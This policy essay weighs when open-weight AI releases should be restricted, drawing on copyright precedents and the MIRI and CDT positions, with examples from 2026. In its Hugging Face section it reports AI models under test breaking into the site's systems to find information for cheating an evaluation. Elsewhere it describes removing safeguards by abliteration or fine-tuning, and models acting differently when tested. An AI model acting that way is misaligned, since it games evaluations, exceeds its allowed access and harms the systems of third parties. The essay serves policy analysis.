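# When should the release of an open-weight AI model be restricted? Legitimate uses against expert warnings of self-improvement

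## What is an open-weight release, and why is restricting one a hard question?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. Companies and researchers around the world build on these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The objection to publishing the most capable ones is that nobody can take them back, whatever people later find they can do. One fear is that published models will help AI systems build better AI systems where nobody can watch or slow the work. Governments have to decide whether that fear ever justifies holding a model back and, if so, which models.

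### What the holder of the weights can do

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well and carries out tasks as its developer wants. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished model costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

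Most people use AI models through hosted access, where the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests and receive answers. The developer can read the requests, block some of them and close accounts. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. Some companies control all your interactions with the helper, whereas an open-weight model is a helper you "just get to take home".

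Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately. A hospital or law firm can therefore keep its records on its own machines, and no outsider learns what anyone asked. Users can also run as many copies as their chips allow. Researchers can inspect the calculations inside the model as well as its answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made independent safety research possible on a system close to the best of its day. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Bengio and colleagues mention minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes as typical purposes.

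People who run the model themselves can also remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, which the user can leave switched off. Others are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Further training can undo this, as can "abliteration", a technique that suppresses refusals by altering the model itself. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, by searching for "abliterated". Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so protective techniques can at best make the job laborious. Users also trick hosted models into breaking their rules, but the developer of a hosted model may notice and fix the fault.

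Finally, the holder can pass copies on, altered or not.

Anyone may run a model like K3, but it is far too large for a personal computer. The copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card on Dell's pages lists a data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips as the compatible machine. In practice, only companies, universities, governments and others able to rent such hardware run the full model. Open-weight is also a weaker term than open source, which normally implies that the developer has published the training code and data under a permissive licence. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, whose weights Meta published under restrictive licence terms without releasing the training code.

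### Why a release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main hosted models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies they had already downloaded.

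Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users. But a determined user can still get the model if any copy survives. Faults also persist because firms that have built a product on a model do not always install the repaired version.

Because published weights can't be recalled, regulators have to judge a release on what is known beforehand, while a decision about a hosted model can change every week as evidence comes in. Withholding weights is reversible, since the developer can publish them later. Published weights may still matter less once a better model is available. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of K3's successor a hundred days after those of K3.

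### From hosted access to full publication

Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The version below is condensed and adds how much control the developer keeps under each option.

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Decide everything |
| Hosted access, through an app or a programming interface | Send requests and use the answers | Monitor, limit or end the use |
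| Hosted access with fine-tuning | Retrain a version that stays on the developer's servers | Check the training examples, monitor the use, delete the version |
| Open weights | Run, inspect, retrain and copy the model | Stop offering the download |
| Weights with training data and code | All of this, and study or repeat the training | Stop offering the download |

Staged release moves a model down this table over time, giving access to selected users first and to everyone later. Casper and colleagues write that this lets a developer watch for unexpected uses while access is still limited, and change the safeguards or the release plan before releasing the weights.

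Moonshot's recent launches somewhat resemble a staged release. The company served K3 from its own machines for eleven days before it published the weights. In the autumn it also hosted the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights, and announced at the launch that they would follow by 4 November, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. But the hosted service was a commercial product, not a trial with chosen testers, and both times the company had named the publication date in advance. A staged release protects people only if problems found during one stage can delay or cancel the next.

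### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. People often use the term for weaker things, and the differences matter for any rule that depends on its meaning.

The weakest form is assistance, in which people decide what to investigate and AI writes code, runs experiments or searches the literature for them. Open-weight models already do some of this. Moonshot advertises K3 for optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips, which is a normal part of an AI researcher's job.

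Automation goes further because AI systems do most of the research, including choosing the experiments, while people supervise or set the goals. This could make progress much faster without making it accelerate. If human teams need twelve months to develop each new generation of models and an automated laboratory works three times as fast, each generation would take the laboratory four months, with no further speedup.

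For AI improving AI to become a self-accelerating loop, each new generation must also shorten the time to the next. If each step takes half as long as the one before, the steps last four months, two months, one month and so on, and even an endless series of them fits into eight months. In general, if the first step takes *T* months and each later step takes *r* times as long as the one before, with *r* below 1, the total never exceeds *T*/(1 − *r*). Real development would not follow that formula for long, because limits on chips and electricity and the time needed for experiments would slow it down. *r* also need not be below 1. If improvements become harder to find faster than the models become better at finding them, the steps might take four months, then five, then more than six, so AI would still be improving AI, but at a slowing pace.

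So evidence that AI helps researchers, even a great deal, bears on how near the automated laboratory is, but it does not establish that a loop has begun or that one would speed up. People worry mostly about pace. If generations follow each other in weeks, there is little time to find out whether the newest system is safe before it has built another. Bengio and colleagues consider three courses plausible between now and 2030: a slowdown, continued progress at recent rates, and a dramatic acceleration, for instance because AI begins to speed up AI research.

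### Kimi K3 and the summer of 2026

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day, it replaced Fable 5, the most advanced model offered by the American company Anthropic, at the top of a widely watched ranking for web-interface programming. According to The Wire China, no Chinese model had led that ranking before. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat the best American closed models on some tasks and lost to them on others. Demand was so heavy that the company ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions within days. Krywko (2026) observed in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other firms host the model. Moonshot had promised to publish them by 27 July and did so on time.

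The US government reacted before the weights were released. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described renewed efforts inside the government to limit Chinese open-weight models. Officials had considered several measures the year before, including putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. This would in effect have cut off American firms from those laboratories unless the firms had a licence. Officials also considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Colleagues who feared harm to innovation blocked all of these measures. Axios relied on unnamed sources and the White House did not comment, so it is hard to judge how close any measure came to adoption.

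By the end of that week the administration's public position had become more selective. It defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of covertly training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent kept sanctions "on the table". Technology companies protested, including more than 70 that signed an open letter, and the administration backed off for the time being, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a summary of New York Times reporting. In November officials were discussing whether to make US firms disclose their use of Chinese models, a much milder step.

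The grounds in these accounts were theft of technology, security and dependence on China, not self-improvement. That limits what can be learned from the episode, because a measure based on those grounds depends on who made a model and would not cover an equally capable American one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban and instead asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

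On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. The strongest American one, Amazon Ergo, was nearly as capable, and its weights had come out two days earlier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that Kimi was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models and Ergo about six, but noted that laboratories may have stronger unreleased models.

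### The problem in one case

Ordinary businesses now rely on these models. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that the makers of Cursor, a programming tool, built one of their own models on a version of Kimi, and that the delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that such use is widespread in the American economy and that much of it is hard to track.

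Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a stronger model. Thousands of firms plan to use it for lawful work of this kind. Some of the experts who have tested it warn that many copies together can do most of what an AI research team does, and that anyone with enough chips could secretly use them to develop a successor. Other experts conclude from the same tests that the model is just a good assistant. They add that a competitor will probably publish something as capable within months.

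If officials hold the model back and the warning is wrong, the firms lose some months of use and pay more for hosted access in the meantime, but they can have the weights later. If officials release it and the warning is right, no later order will retrieve the files. Taken alone, that comparison favours waiting, but it would also favour waiting for every capable model that some expert was willing to warn about.

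## What does the proposed test say, and where do its two halves come from?

A rule for such cases has to settle how much a warning counts against a model's ordinary usefulness. One simple test would have officials ask two questions before they restrict the publication of a model's weights:

- The uses condition: does the model have substantial legitimate uses?
- The warning condition: do experts warn that publishing the weights would raise the risk of dangerous self-improvement?

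This test is a reconstruction, and nobody appears to have published its two conditions as a single test. The wording of the uses condition comes from American copyright law, and the warning condition condenses an argument that safety researchers make about irreversible releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from a European think tank, compared practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

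The two questions do not yet make a rule, because they leave open what officials should do when the answer to both is yes.

### Three readings

Under what might be called the shield reading, a model with substantial legitimate uses may be published whatever experts say, so a warning matters only for a model with few such uses. Under the veto reading, a warning from qualified experts is enough to block publication, however substantial the uses. Under the weighing reading, officials compare what users would lose from a restriction with how much publication would add to the risk, and either can outweigh the other.

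A hypothetical developer wants to publish the weights of its model, Juniper. In one version, Juniper is a general assistant that thousands of firms plan to use for customer service, programming and translation. In another, the developer has trained it so narrowly for designing AI training runs that hardly anyone else has a use for it. In each version, the experts who tested Juniper may or may not warn against publication.

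| Juniper's legitimate uses | Expert warning | Shield reading | Veto reading | Weighing reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Absent | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Low | Absent | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Low | Present | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| High | Present | Publish | Restrict | Depends on the size of the benefit and of the added risk |

The table is based on two assumptions. The first is that a restriction needs a reason, so even a nearly useless Juniper is released if nobody warns against it. The second is that "low" means close to nothing. On the weighing reading, even modest uses could outweigh a weak warning.

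The readings disagree only in the last row, but nearly every model whose release is seriously disputed belongs there. A language model strong enough to prompt warnings is normally also strong enough to write code and answer customers. The shield reading would therefore, in effect, never restrict the release of a general-purpose model. The veto reading has the opposite defect, because officials could delete the uses condition and get the same result in all four rows. Both conditions matter only under the weighing reading, but it is also the only reading that gives no answer until someone has estimated both sides.

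Published positions on open weights come close to some of these readings. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) favor weighing. They want policymakers to balance innovation, democratic access, safety and national security separately for each component of an AI system, such as the weights, the training data and the source code. The Tech Policy Press commentary *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* is closer to a veto because it calls for a ban on models that fail a mandatory safety review, although a failed review is much more definite than a warning. The closest match to the shield reading comes from a dispute about video recorders.

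### The video recorder

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder. Some owners were recording the studios' programmes from television, and the studios argued that Sony was liable because it had sold the recorders. They asked for damages, Sony's profits and an order against making and selling the Betamax. The studios lost five to four in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

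The majority borrowed a rule from patent law. Sellers may be liable for a buyer's infringement if they knowingly sell a part made specially for a patented machine, but not if they sell an ordinary article with other substantial uses. Otherwise the patent holder would control the sale of things that the patent does not cover. For copying equipment, the Court required only that the device be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this standard easily. Surveys by both sides showed that most owners mainly recorded a programme to watch it once later. The Court considered this lawful, and the studios had failed to prove that it harmed them.

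The word "capable" covers potential uses as well as existing ones, so it suits a model that nobody outside the company has run yet. The Court declined to say how much use is "substantial", since recording for later viewing was enough by any measure.

The question arose again with free file-sharing programs. A statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. Lower courts had nevertheless cleared the distributors, because people could also use the programs lawfully. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court set that judgment aside and held that anyone who distributes a device with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the device also has lawful uses. There was strong evidence that the distributors had this aim. They had tried to attract users of Napster,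 an earlier file-sharing service that copyright holders had sued. They had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, and their advertising revenue grew as more people used the programs.

Applied to AI, this limit would cover a developer that advertised its weights as a way to build a dangerous successor without regulators noticing, but not one that merely knew somebody might try.

Six of the justices also considered what counts as substantial, and they split three to three on the same record. Stephen Breyer thought it was enough that about 10% of the files were lawful, given that lawful sharing was likely to grow. He pointed out that programme owners had agreed to only about 9% of Betamax recordings. Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the evidence was too thin to settle the matter, because even a large number of lawful copies may be insubstantial compared with a far larger number of unlawful ones.

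The law has since moved further in the seller's favour. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the finding of liability that an internet provider had appealed. Music companies had sent the provider 163,148 notices about infringement on its subscribers' connections in roughly two years, and a jury had awarded them a billion dollars. The Court held that a provider is not liable merely because it knows some customers will infringe. It must have encouraged them to infringe or sold a service tailored to infringement. This is about as near as the law comes to the shield reading, because many specific warnings did not make the provider liable.

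Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the rule was too narrow. Under older common-law principles, she wrote, someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person could be liable even without wanting the shooting to happen. Even that broader rule would not cover most AI developers, who do not know which downloader, if any, will do something dangerous. Sotomayor cited the Court's refusal to hold gun makers responsible for violence by Mexican drug cartels, although the makers knew that some of the sales supplying the cartels were illegal.

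Before the Court decided *Cox*, Ben Anderson argued in a New York University law journal that the *Sony* rule may shield a model's developer, but only if the developer has no continuing relationship with its users and does nothing else that suggests an intent to encourage infringement. If so, a developer that publishes weights and has no further contact with users is safer in court than one that keeps the model on its own servers, where it can still correct faults. *Cox* seems to weaken that contrast, because the internet provider had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and still escaped this kind of liability. Even so, a doctrine that may reward a company for giving up control is an odd basis for a safety rule.

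### Why a rule about copying fits badly

Copyright infringement is a bounded harm, and a court can order someone to compensate for it with money. *Cox* involved 10,017 works, and the statute allowed damages of up to $150,000 for each. Copyright owners can also sue individual copiers, although that is slow. If someone used published weights to build a system that people could not control, the loss might be unlimited, and perhaps nobody could compensate for it. Copyright law can tolerate some misuse for the sake of useful products, but that tolerance is much harder to justify when a single case of misuse could be irreparable.

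The copyright rule also has a different purpose, which is to establish when a court may infer from a sale alone that the seller meant buyers to break the law. A court may infer this if the device is useful only for infringement, but not if it has many uses. For self-improvement, the developer's intent hardly matters. A company with good intentions can publish weights that somebody else turns into something dangerous, and legitimate uses of other copies, such as customer service, don't change how likely that is.

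The proportion of legitimate users is also misleading here. In the file-sharing case, the unlawful share of the copying was a fair guide to the size of the problem. But if a million people download Juniper and one of them runs a dangerous self-improvement project, the release may have been a terrible mistake even though 99.9999% of the users are legitimate.

The concern for people outside the dispute does carry over. The two studios together had well under 10% of the television market, and the ban they sought in addition to compensation would have affected viewers and producers of all the rest. The trial judge thought that taking a tool with some lawful uses away from the public would be an extremely harsh remedy, whatever share of recording turned out to be illegal. An order against publishing a model would likewise fall mostly on people who had done nothing wrong, and it would also raise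 free-speech objections. That is a good reason to count the loss of legitimate uses against a restriction, but it doesn't follow that those uses should always outweigh the case for one.

### Precaution and the burden of proof

The warning condition draws on precautionary reasoning, which is familiar from environmental policy. If an action might cause grave and irreversible harm, society may stop the action before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. The milder form of this idea holds only that uncertainty does not justify inaction. The stricter form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act, who must show that the action is safe.

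The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, took the stricter view. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), whose *Policy Approaches* later set out arguments for restricting weights, had asked for comments on the subject. MIRI (2024) replied that publishing weights is appropriate only if one can be confident that it "will not cause significant harm". That threshold is lower than catastrophe, although catastrophe was MIRI's main concern.

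MIRI argued that no method could reliably predict a model's abilities before training or rule any out afterwards. People find better ways of prompting a model, connect it to other software or train it further, so a model that seemed harmless at release may later turn out to be capable of much more. By then nobody can recall the weights. MIRI also made the moral argument that developers should not impose extreme risks on a public that has not consented to them.

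MIRI described how a developer could meet this burden for misuse by people. Evaluators, including some from outside the company, use every feasible enhancement to try to get the model to help with dangerous tasks such as developing a biological weapon. If they fail, and have good reason to think they have drawn out the model's full ability, the model may count as safe. MIRI had no adequate test for harm that a model might do on its own. Models may recognise a test and behave differently. Even if researchers could establish that a model lacked a dangerous ability, which MIRI considered infeasible at the time, somebody could probably train the ability into the published weights.

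On those premises, no developer of a sufficiently powerful model could meet the burden, so the rule would in practice be a ban. MIRI more or less accepted this, concluding from Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks that it would not be appropriate to make the weights of sufficiently powerful models public.

It did not object to the open models of 2024 in the same way, on the grounds that they were too weak to cause a catastrophe. It acknowledged that outside researchers learn a great deal from open access, and for stronger models it proposed that the government support limited access to their internals instead. So in 2024 a developer could cite a model's weakness as a reason to be confident that it would not cause a catastrophe. That argument is much less convincing for a model as strong as Kimi K3.

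Developers also have less time to gain confidence by watching a comparable hosted model in use. MIRI roughly estimated that open models trailed closed ones by two years, while Raschka recently estimated the gap at three months.

MIRI never mentioned self-improvement by name. Its closest remark was that published training data and code could speed up AI progress by incautious or malicious groups, who would have stronger models to build on. It also feared that a future model might copy its own weights somewhere nobody could monitor it. The warning condition therefore applies MIRI's concern about irreversible release to a danger that MIRI did not spell out.

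The proposed test is also more lenient than MIRI's rule. If nobody has tested Juniper, nobody has warned about it, and all three readings of the test allow publication. Under MIRI's rule the developer would have to wait, because a lack of evidence does not justify confidence. The Centre for Future Generations, which published *Beyond the Binary*, also puts the burden on the developer but asks for somewhat less. Developers could open a model once there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks.

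On 27 March 2024, the same day as MIRI, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, sent the same agency nearly the opposite advice. CDT (2024) warned against broad regulation "based on speculative risks". It wanted rigorous research on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond closed models and technologies such as the internet. It doubted scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, because nobody had explained how a model would get the physical assets it would need. It also argued that people defending against such a system would have more capable models too. CDT worried that restriction could itself be dangerous, because if a handful of closed systems dominated, a handful of companies would decide what knowledge and expression people could get from them. This partly answers MIRI's argument from consent, since the public has not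 agreed to that arrangement either.

CDT's demand for evidence works well where harm builds up gradually. If open models made phishing emails more effective, investigators could measure the increase and governments could respond while the damage was still limited. With self-improvement, the convincing evidence might be a system that somebody had already built from the published weights. MIRI's demand for confidence avoids that problem, but it treats every powerful model alike, whether the model is dangerous or merely impossible to prove safe. The warning condition falls between the two because it requires somebody to give a reason for concern about publication, but not to prove that the harm will happen.

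### Four undefined words

How well that compromise works depends on four words that the test leaves undefined: "substantial", "legitimate", "expert" and "warn".

Officials could measure whether uses are substantial by the number of users, by their share of all use, or by the value users would lose without the model. They would also have to decide which uses to count. In *Grokster*, Ginsburg criticized the lower courts for not sharply separating the uses of two particular programs from those of file-sharing technology in general. Officials could easily make the same mistake with AI by counting everything people do with open-weight models. That would overstate what people would lose if Juniper were withheld, because many of the firms that had planned to adopt it could run another open-weight model.

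"Legitimate" is harder to define. In *Sony* it meant, in effect, that a use did not infringe copyright. If it means lawful here, then AI research is legitimate, including research that AI systems carry out themselves. A start-up that used Juniper to design and train a better model would be using it legitimately, but might also be doing what the experts had warned about. The same activity would then count both for and against restricting the model's release. Even the narrow version of Juniper, which is good only for designing training runs, would have substantial legitimate uses if enough laboratories wanted it.

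Deciding who counts as an expert is a separate problem. An expert might be someone who has tested the model, any accomplished AI researcher, or an employee of a competitor that sells hosted access and would profit from a ban.

The test doesn't specify whether a warning must be about the particular model or can be about AI in general. MIRI warned about future systems and thought that existing ones were probably not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. If general warnings count, experts have already met the condition for every powerful model built from now on. If a warning has to concern the particular model, somebody independent needs access to it before publication, and the developer may be the only one who can grant that. The test also doesn't specify whether experts must put a number on the risk or may say only that publication "could" increase it. On the veto reading, the mildest statement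 that qualifies as a warning is enough to stop a release, so these details can determine whether a model is released.

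## What legitimate uses would be lost, and could a narrower release keep them?

Firms that could not get a new model's weights would still have their existing models, hosted access and downloadable models from rival developers. They would lose only what the new weights add to the best of these alternatives, which is almost nothing for some uses but most of the model's value for a few.

### Cheap, adaptable models for business

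Much of the recent evidence on business use comes from critics of that use. In April 2026 the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on China began investigating why American companies use Chinese models. They collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and published their findings on 20 November. The chairs had some reason to exaggerate how widely the models were used, but no reason to overstate their quality. Even so, the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that companies were choosing the models for their low cost, their adaptability and performance close to that of the best American systems. It also found that no American open-weight model could compete on price and performance. That finding may be out of date, because Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

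To gauge how widely open-weight models are used, the chairs relied partly on data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to whichever model the customer picks. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of the American token requests OpenRouter handled went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. (Tokens are the short pieces of text by which providers measure use.) The share of open-weight models in all American AI use seems to be unknown. OpenRouter's figure may overstate it, because people who use such a service are probably keener than most to shop around. But OpenRouter has no record of companies that run a model on their own machines, and the chairs thought its data could "drastically understate" the total.

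Price is a large part of the attraction. In a letter to Airbnb's chief executive, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted his public statement that the company preferred Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, though the typical gap is smaller and open weights explain only part of it. The committee chairs say that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with the help of state funds and subsidised computing, and a subsidised company could charge just as little for a model whose weights it kept secret.

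Publishing a model's weights holds prices down by letting other firms host the model and undercut the developer. The developer may still keep some control over these firms. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service.

Adaptation depends more directly on the weights. Airbnb told the investigators that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". Anysphere went further and built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Fine-tuning on a developer's servers might be enough for a firm that wants its customer-service agent to follow a house style. It would suit Anysphere much less, because its main product would then depend on a model that another company could change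 or withdraw.

Yet Anysphere has also told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It has an unusually good alternative in the Grok models, which are developed by SpaceX, its owner since August. Still, if a firm this dependent on Chinese models can consider dropping them, losing one future release would be an expense for most businesses rather than a disaster.

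Organisations that want to process sensitive data privately also need access to model weights, but usually not those of the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, like K3, is too large for ordinary computers, so a small clinic that wants to keep patient records in the building will choose a smaller model whether or not Moonshot publishes this one. A bank or hospital group with its own data centre could run the full model, and would lose that option if Moonshot withheld the weights.

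### What researchers and testers need

Researchers can hardly study a model's internals through a chat window. To find out which calculations produce a refusal, or whether training can erase a piece of knowledge, they have to read and change the weights. Small models are enough for many such experiments, but not all. For example, Casper and colleagues note that it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering of their training data, and experiments on small models alone can't settle that.

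A narrower release could preserve some independent testing. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights. TechInformed reports that they ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, which made their overall estimate less precise. Still, NIST, the American standards agency, reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

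The same agencies had tested American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot request. So testers who have a developer's cooperation can do much of their work even if the weights are not published. Researchers without that cooperation often have to wait until they are.

Testing what a model can do after someone has tampered with it requires the weights, or something close to them, because the tester has to tamper with the model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes as a test before release. Outsiders can run such tests once the weights are public. Their results help with decisions about later models but come too late for the decision to release the model they tested.

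### The break-in at Hugging Face

A striking case for open weights comes from computer security. In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack started when a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in its dataset-processing software, which let the intruder run commands on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected passwords and other credentials and, over a weekend, spread into several internal clusters of computers. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, raised the alarm.

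The security team then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. It first tried leading hosted models, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused.

So the team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They used the model to work out the sequence of events and which credentials the intruder had touched, in hours instead of the usual days. None of the attacker's data, or the credentials mentioned in it, left their company's systems.

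Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack when it published its account on 16 July. Five days later, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had carried out the break-in while OpenAI was testing them with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The models were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI also confirmed that Hugging Face had begun reconstructing the attack with open models before the two companies were in touch.

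This is good evidence that open weights can matter in an emergency. It is also evidence that closed models can be dangerous, since the attackers were closed models whose developer had loosened the safeguards. But it is weaker evidence for publishing each new, stronger model. GLM-5.2 was already public, and the British and American testers found it less capable at hacking than K3, which was well behind the leading American systems. The defenders managed with a weaker model than the attackers had, evidently because making sense of a log is easier than breaking in.

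The refusals came from the providers' policies, and a provider could instead approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them. That would have helped Hugging Face only if the approval had been in place before the attack, and the company would still have had to send its credentials to an outsider. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines, but added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

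### Does openness make AI safer?

On 24 July, a week after that disclosure, the technology companies protesting against possible restrictions made a much broader claim. In a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but said that openness might be one of the most important paths to safety. The letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

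The signatories gave two main reasons. The first is that closed models can fail or be compromised by an intruder in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The second is that open weights let many people look for faults and develop protections. The signatories also argued that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use.

They offered the history of open-source software as evidence, since public scrutiny has often made programs more secure. The comparison only partly supports them. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source code can read the faulty lines, correct them and release a new version, which nearly every user wants. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. And if the flaw is that the model will help with an attack, the people who most want that help will keep the old version.

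Further training can also undo fixes made before a model's release, often within dozens of steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Some models have withstood thousands of steps, but even an attack that long may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Dario Amodei answered the letter three days later on Anthropic's website. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they widen access, increase competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. But he did not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite at least as likely.

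In his example from biology, a sufficiently capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials. Defence would mean developing, making and distributing a vaccine or treatment, which takes years at best. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attacker can use it at once, but most of the defender's work happens in factories and clinics, where the model is of limited help.

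Amodei didn't offer data either. He presented the biological case as a worry and wanted testing before release to settle the question. Both sides also had commercial interests. Many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services or software that people need to run open models, while Anthropic sells hosted access. But commercial interests don't fully explain which side each company took, because OpenAI and Google also signed, and both sell closed models.

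Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The House chairs add that, according to an American developer, Z.ai's newest open-weight model could by September build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in the spring. Removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Z.ai's models have thus helped a defender and may soon help attackers. It is unclear which side has gained more, because nobody has counted the attacks that open models prevented.

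Amodei has the stronger argument on this narrow point, since he only had to show that defenders do not always have the advantage. Who has it seems to depend on how quickly a defender can turn a discovery into protection. A software company can sometimes correct a flaw within hours, whereas protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. For self-improvement, it is unclear what a defender would even do. If somebody used published weights to develop a dangerous successor in secret, other people with the same weights would have no patch to install. They could use the model for safety research, but that defence is slow and uncertain.

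The signatories also list "self-improving models" among the things open weights would let businesses own. They probably mean models that a company keeps retraining on its own data, which may be quite harmless. Still, it is awkward for the uses condition that the industry describes a benefit in terms so close to the subject of the warning condition.

### Which uses need published weights?

The letter's signatories also recommend reserving the most powerful models for the hardest problems and using "efficient, specialized models everywhere else". This is sensible advice, and it implies that restricting only the most powerful models would leave most everyday uses intact.

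Besides hosted access, a developer or regulator has four main alternatives to immediate full publication. Vetted access gives the weights only to approved organisations. Delayed release publishes everything at a later date. The developer can also publish a smaller model and keep the large one on its servers, or publish the full model after removing dangerous material from its training data. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence above, because nobody has measured how well each alternative would serve each group of users.

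| Use | Hosted access | Vetted access to weights | Delayed release | Smaller model | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap commercial use | Mostly works, but with less competition on price | Works for large firms; small ones may not get approval | Works after the wait | Enough for most routine tasks | Works |
| Private handling of data | Works only if the user can trust the host | Works for approved organisations | Works after the wait | Works, and on cheaper machines | Works |
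| Adaptation to special tasks | Partly, through hosted fine-tuning | Works for approved organisations | Works after the wait | Works for narrow tasks | Works, except near the removed subject |
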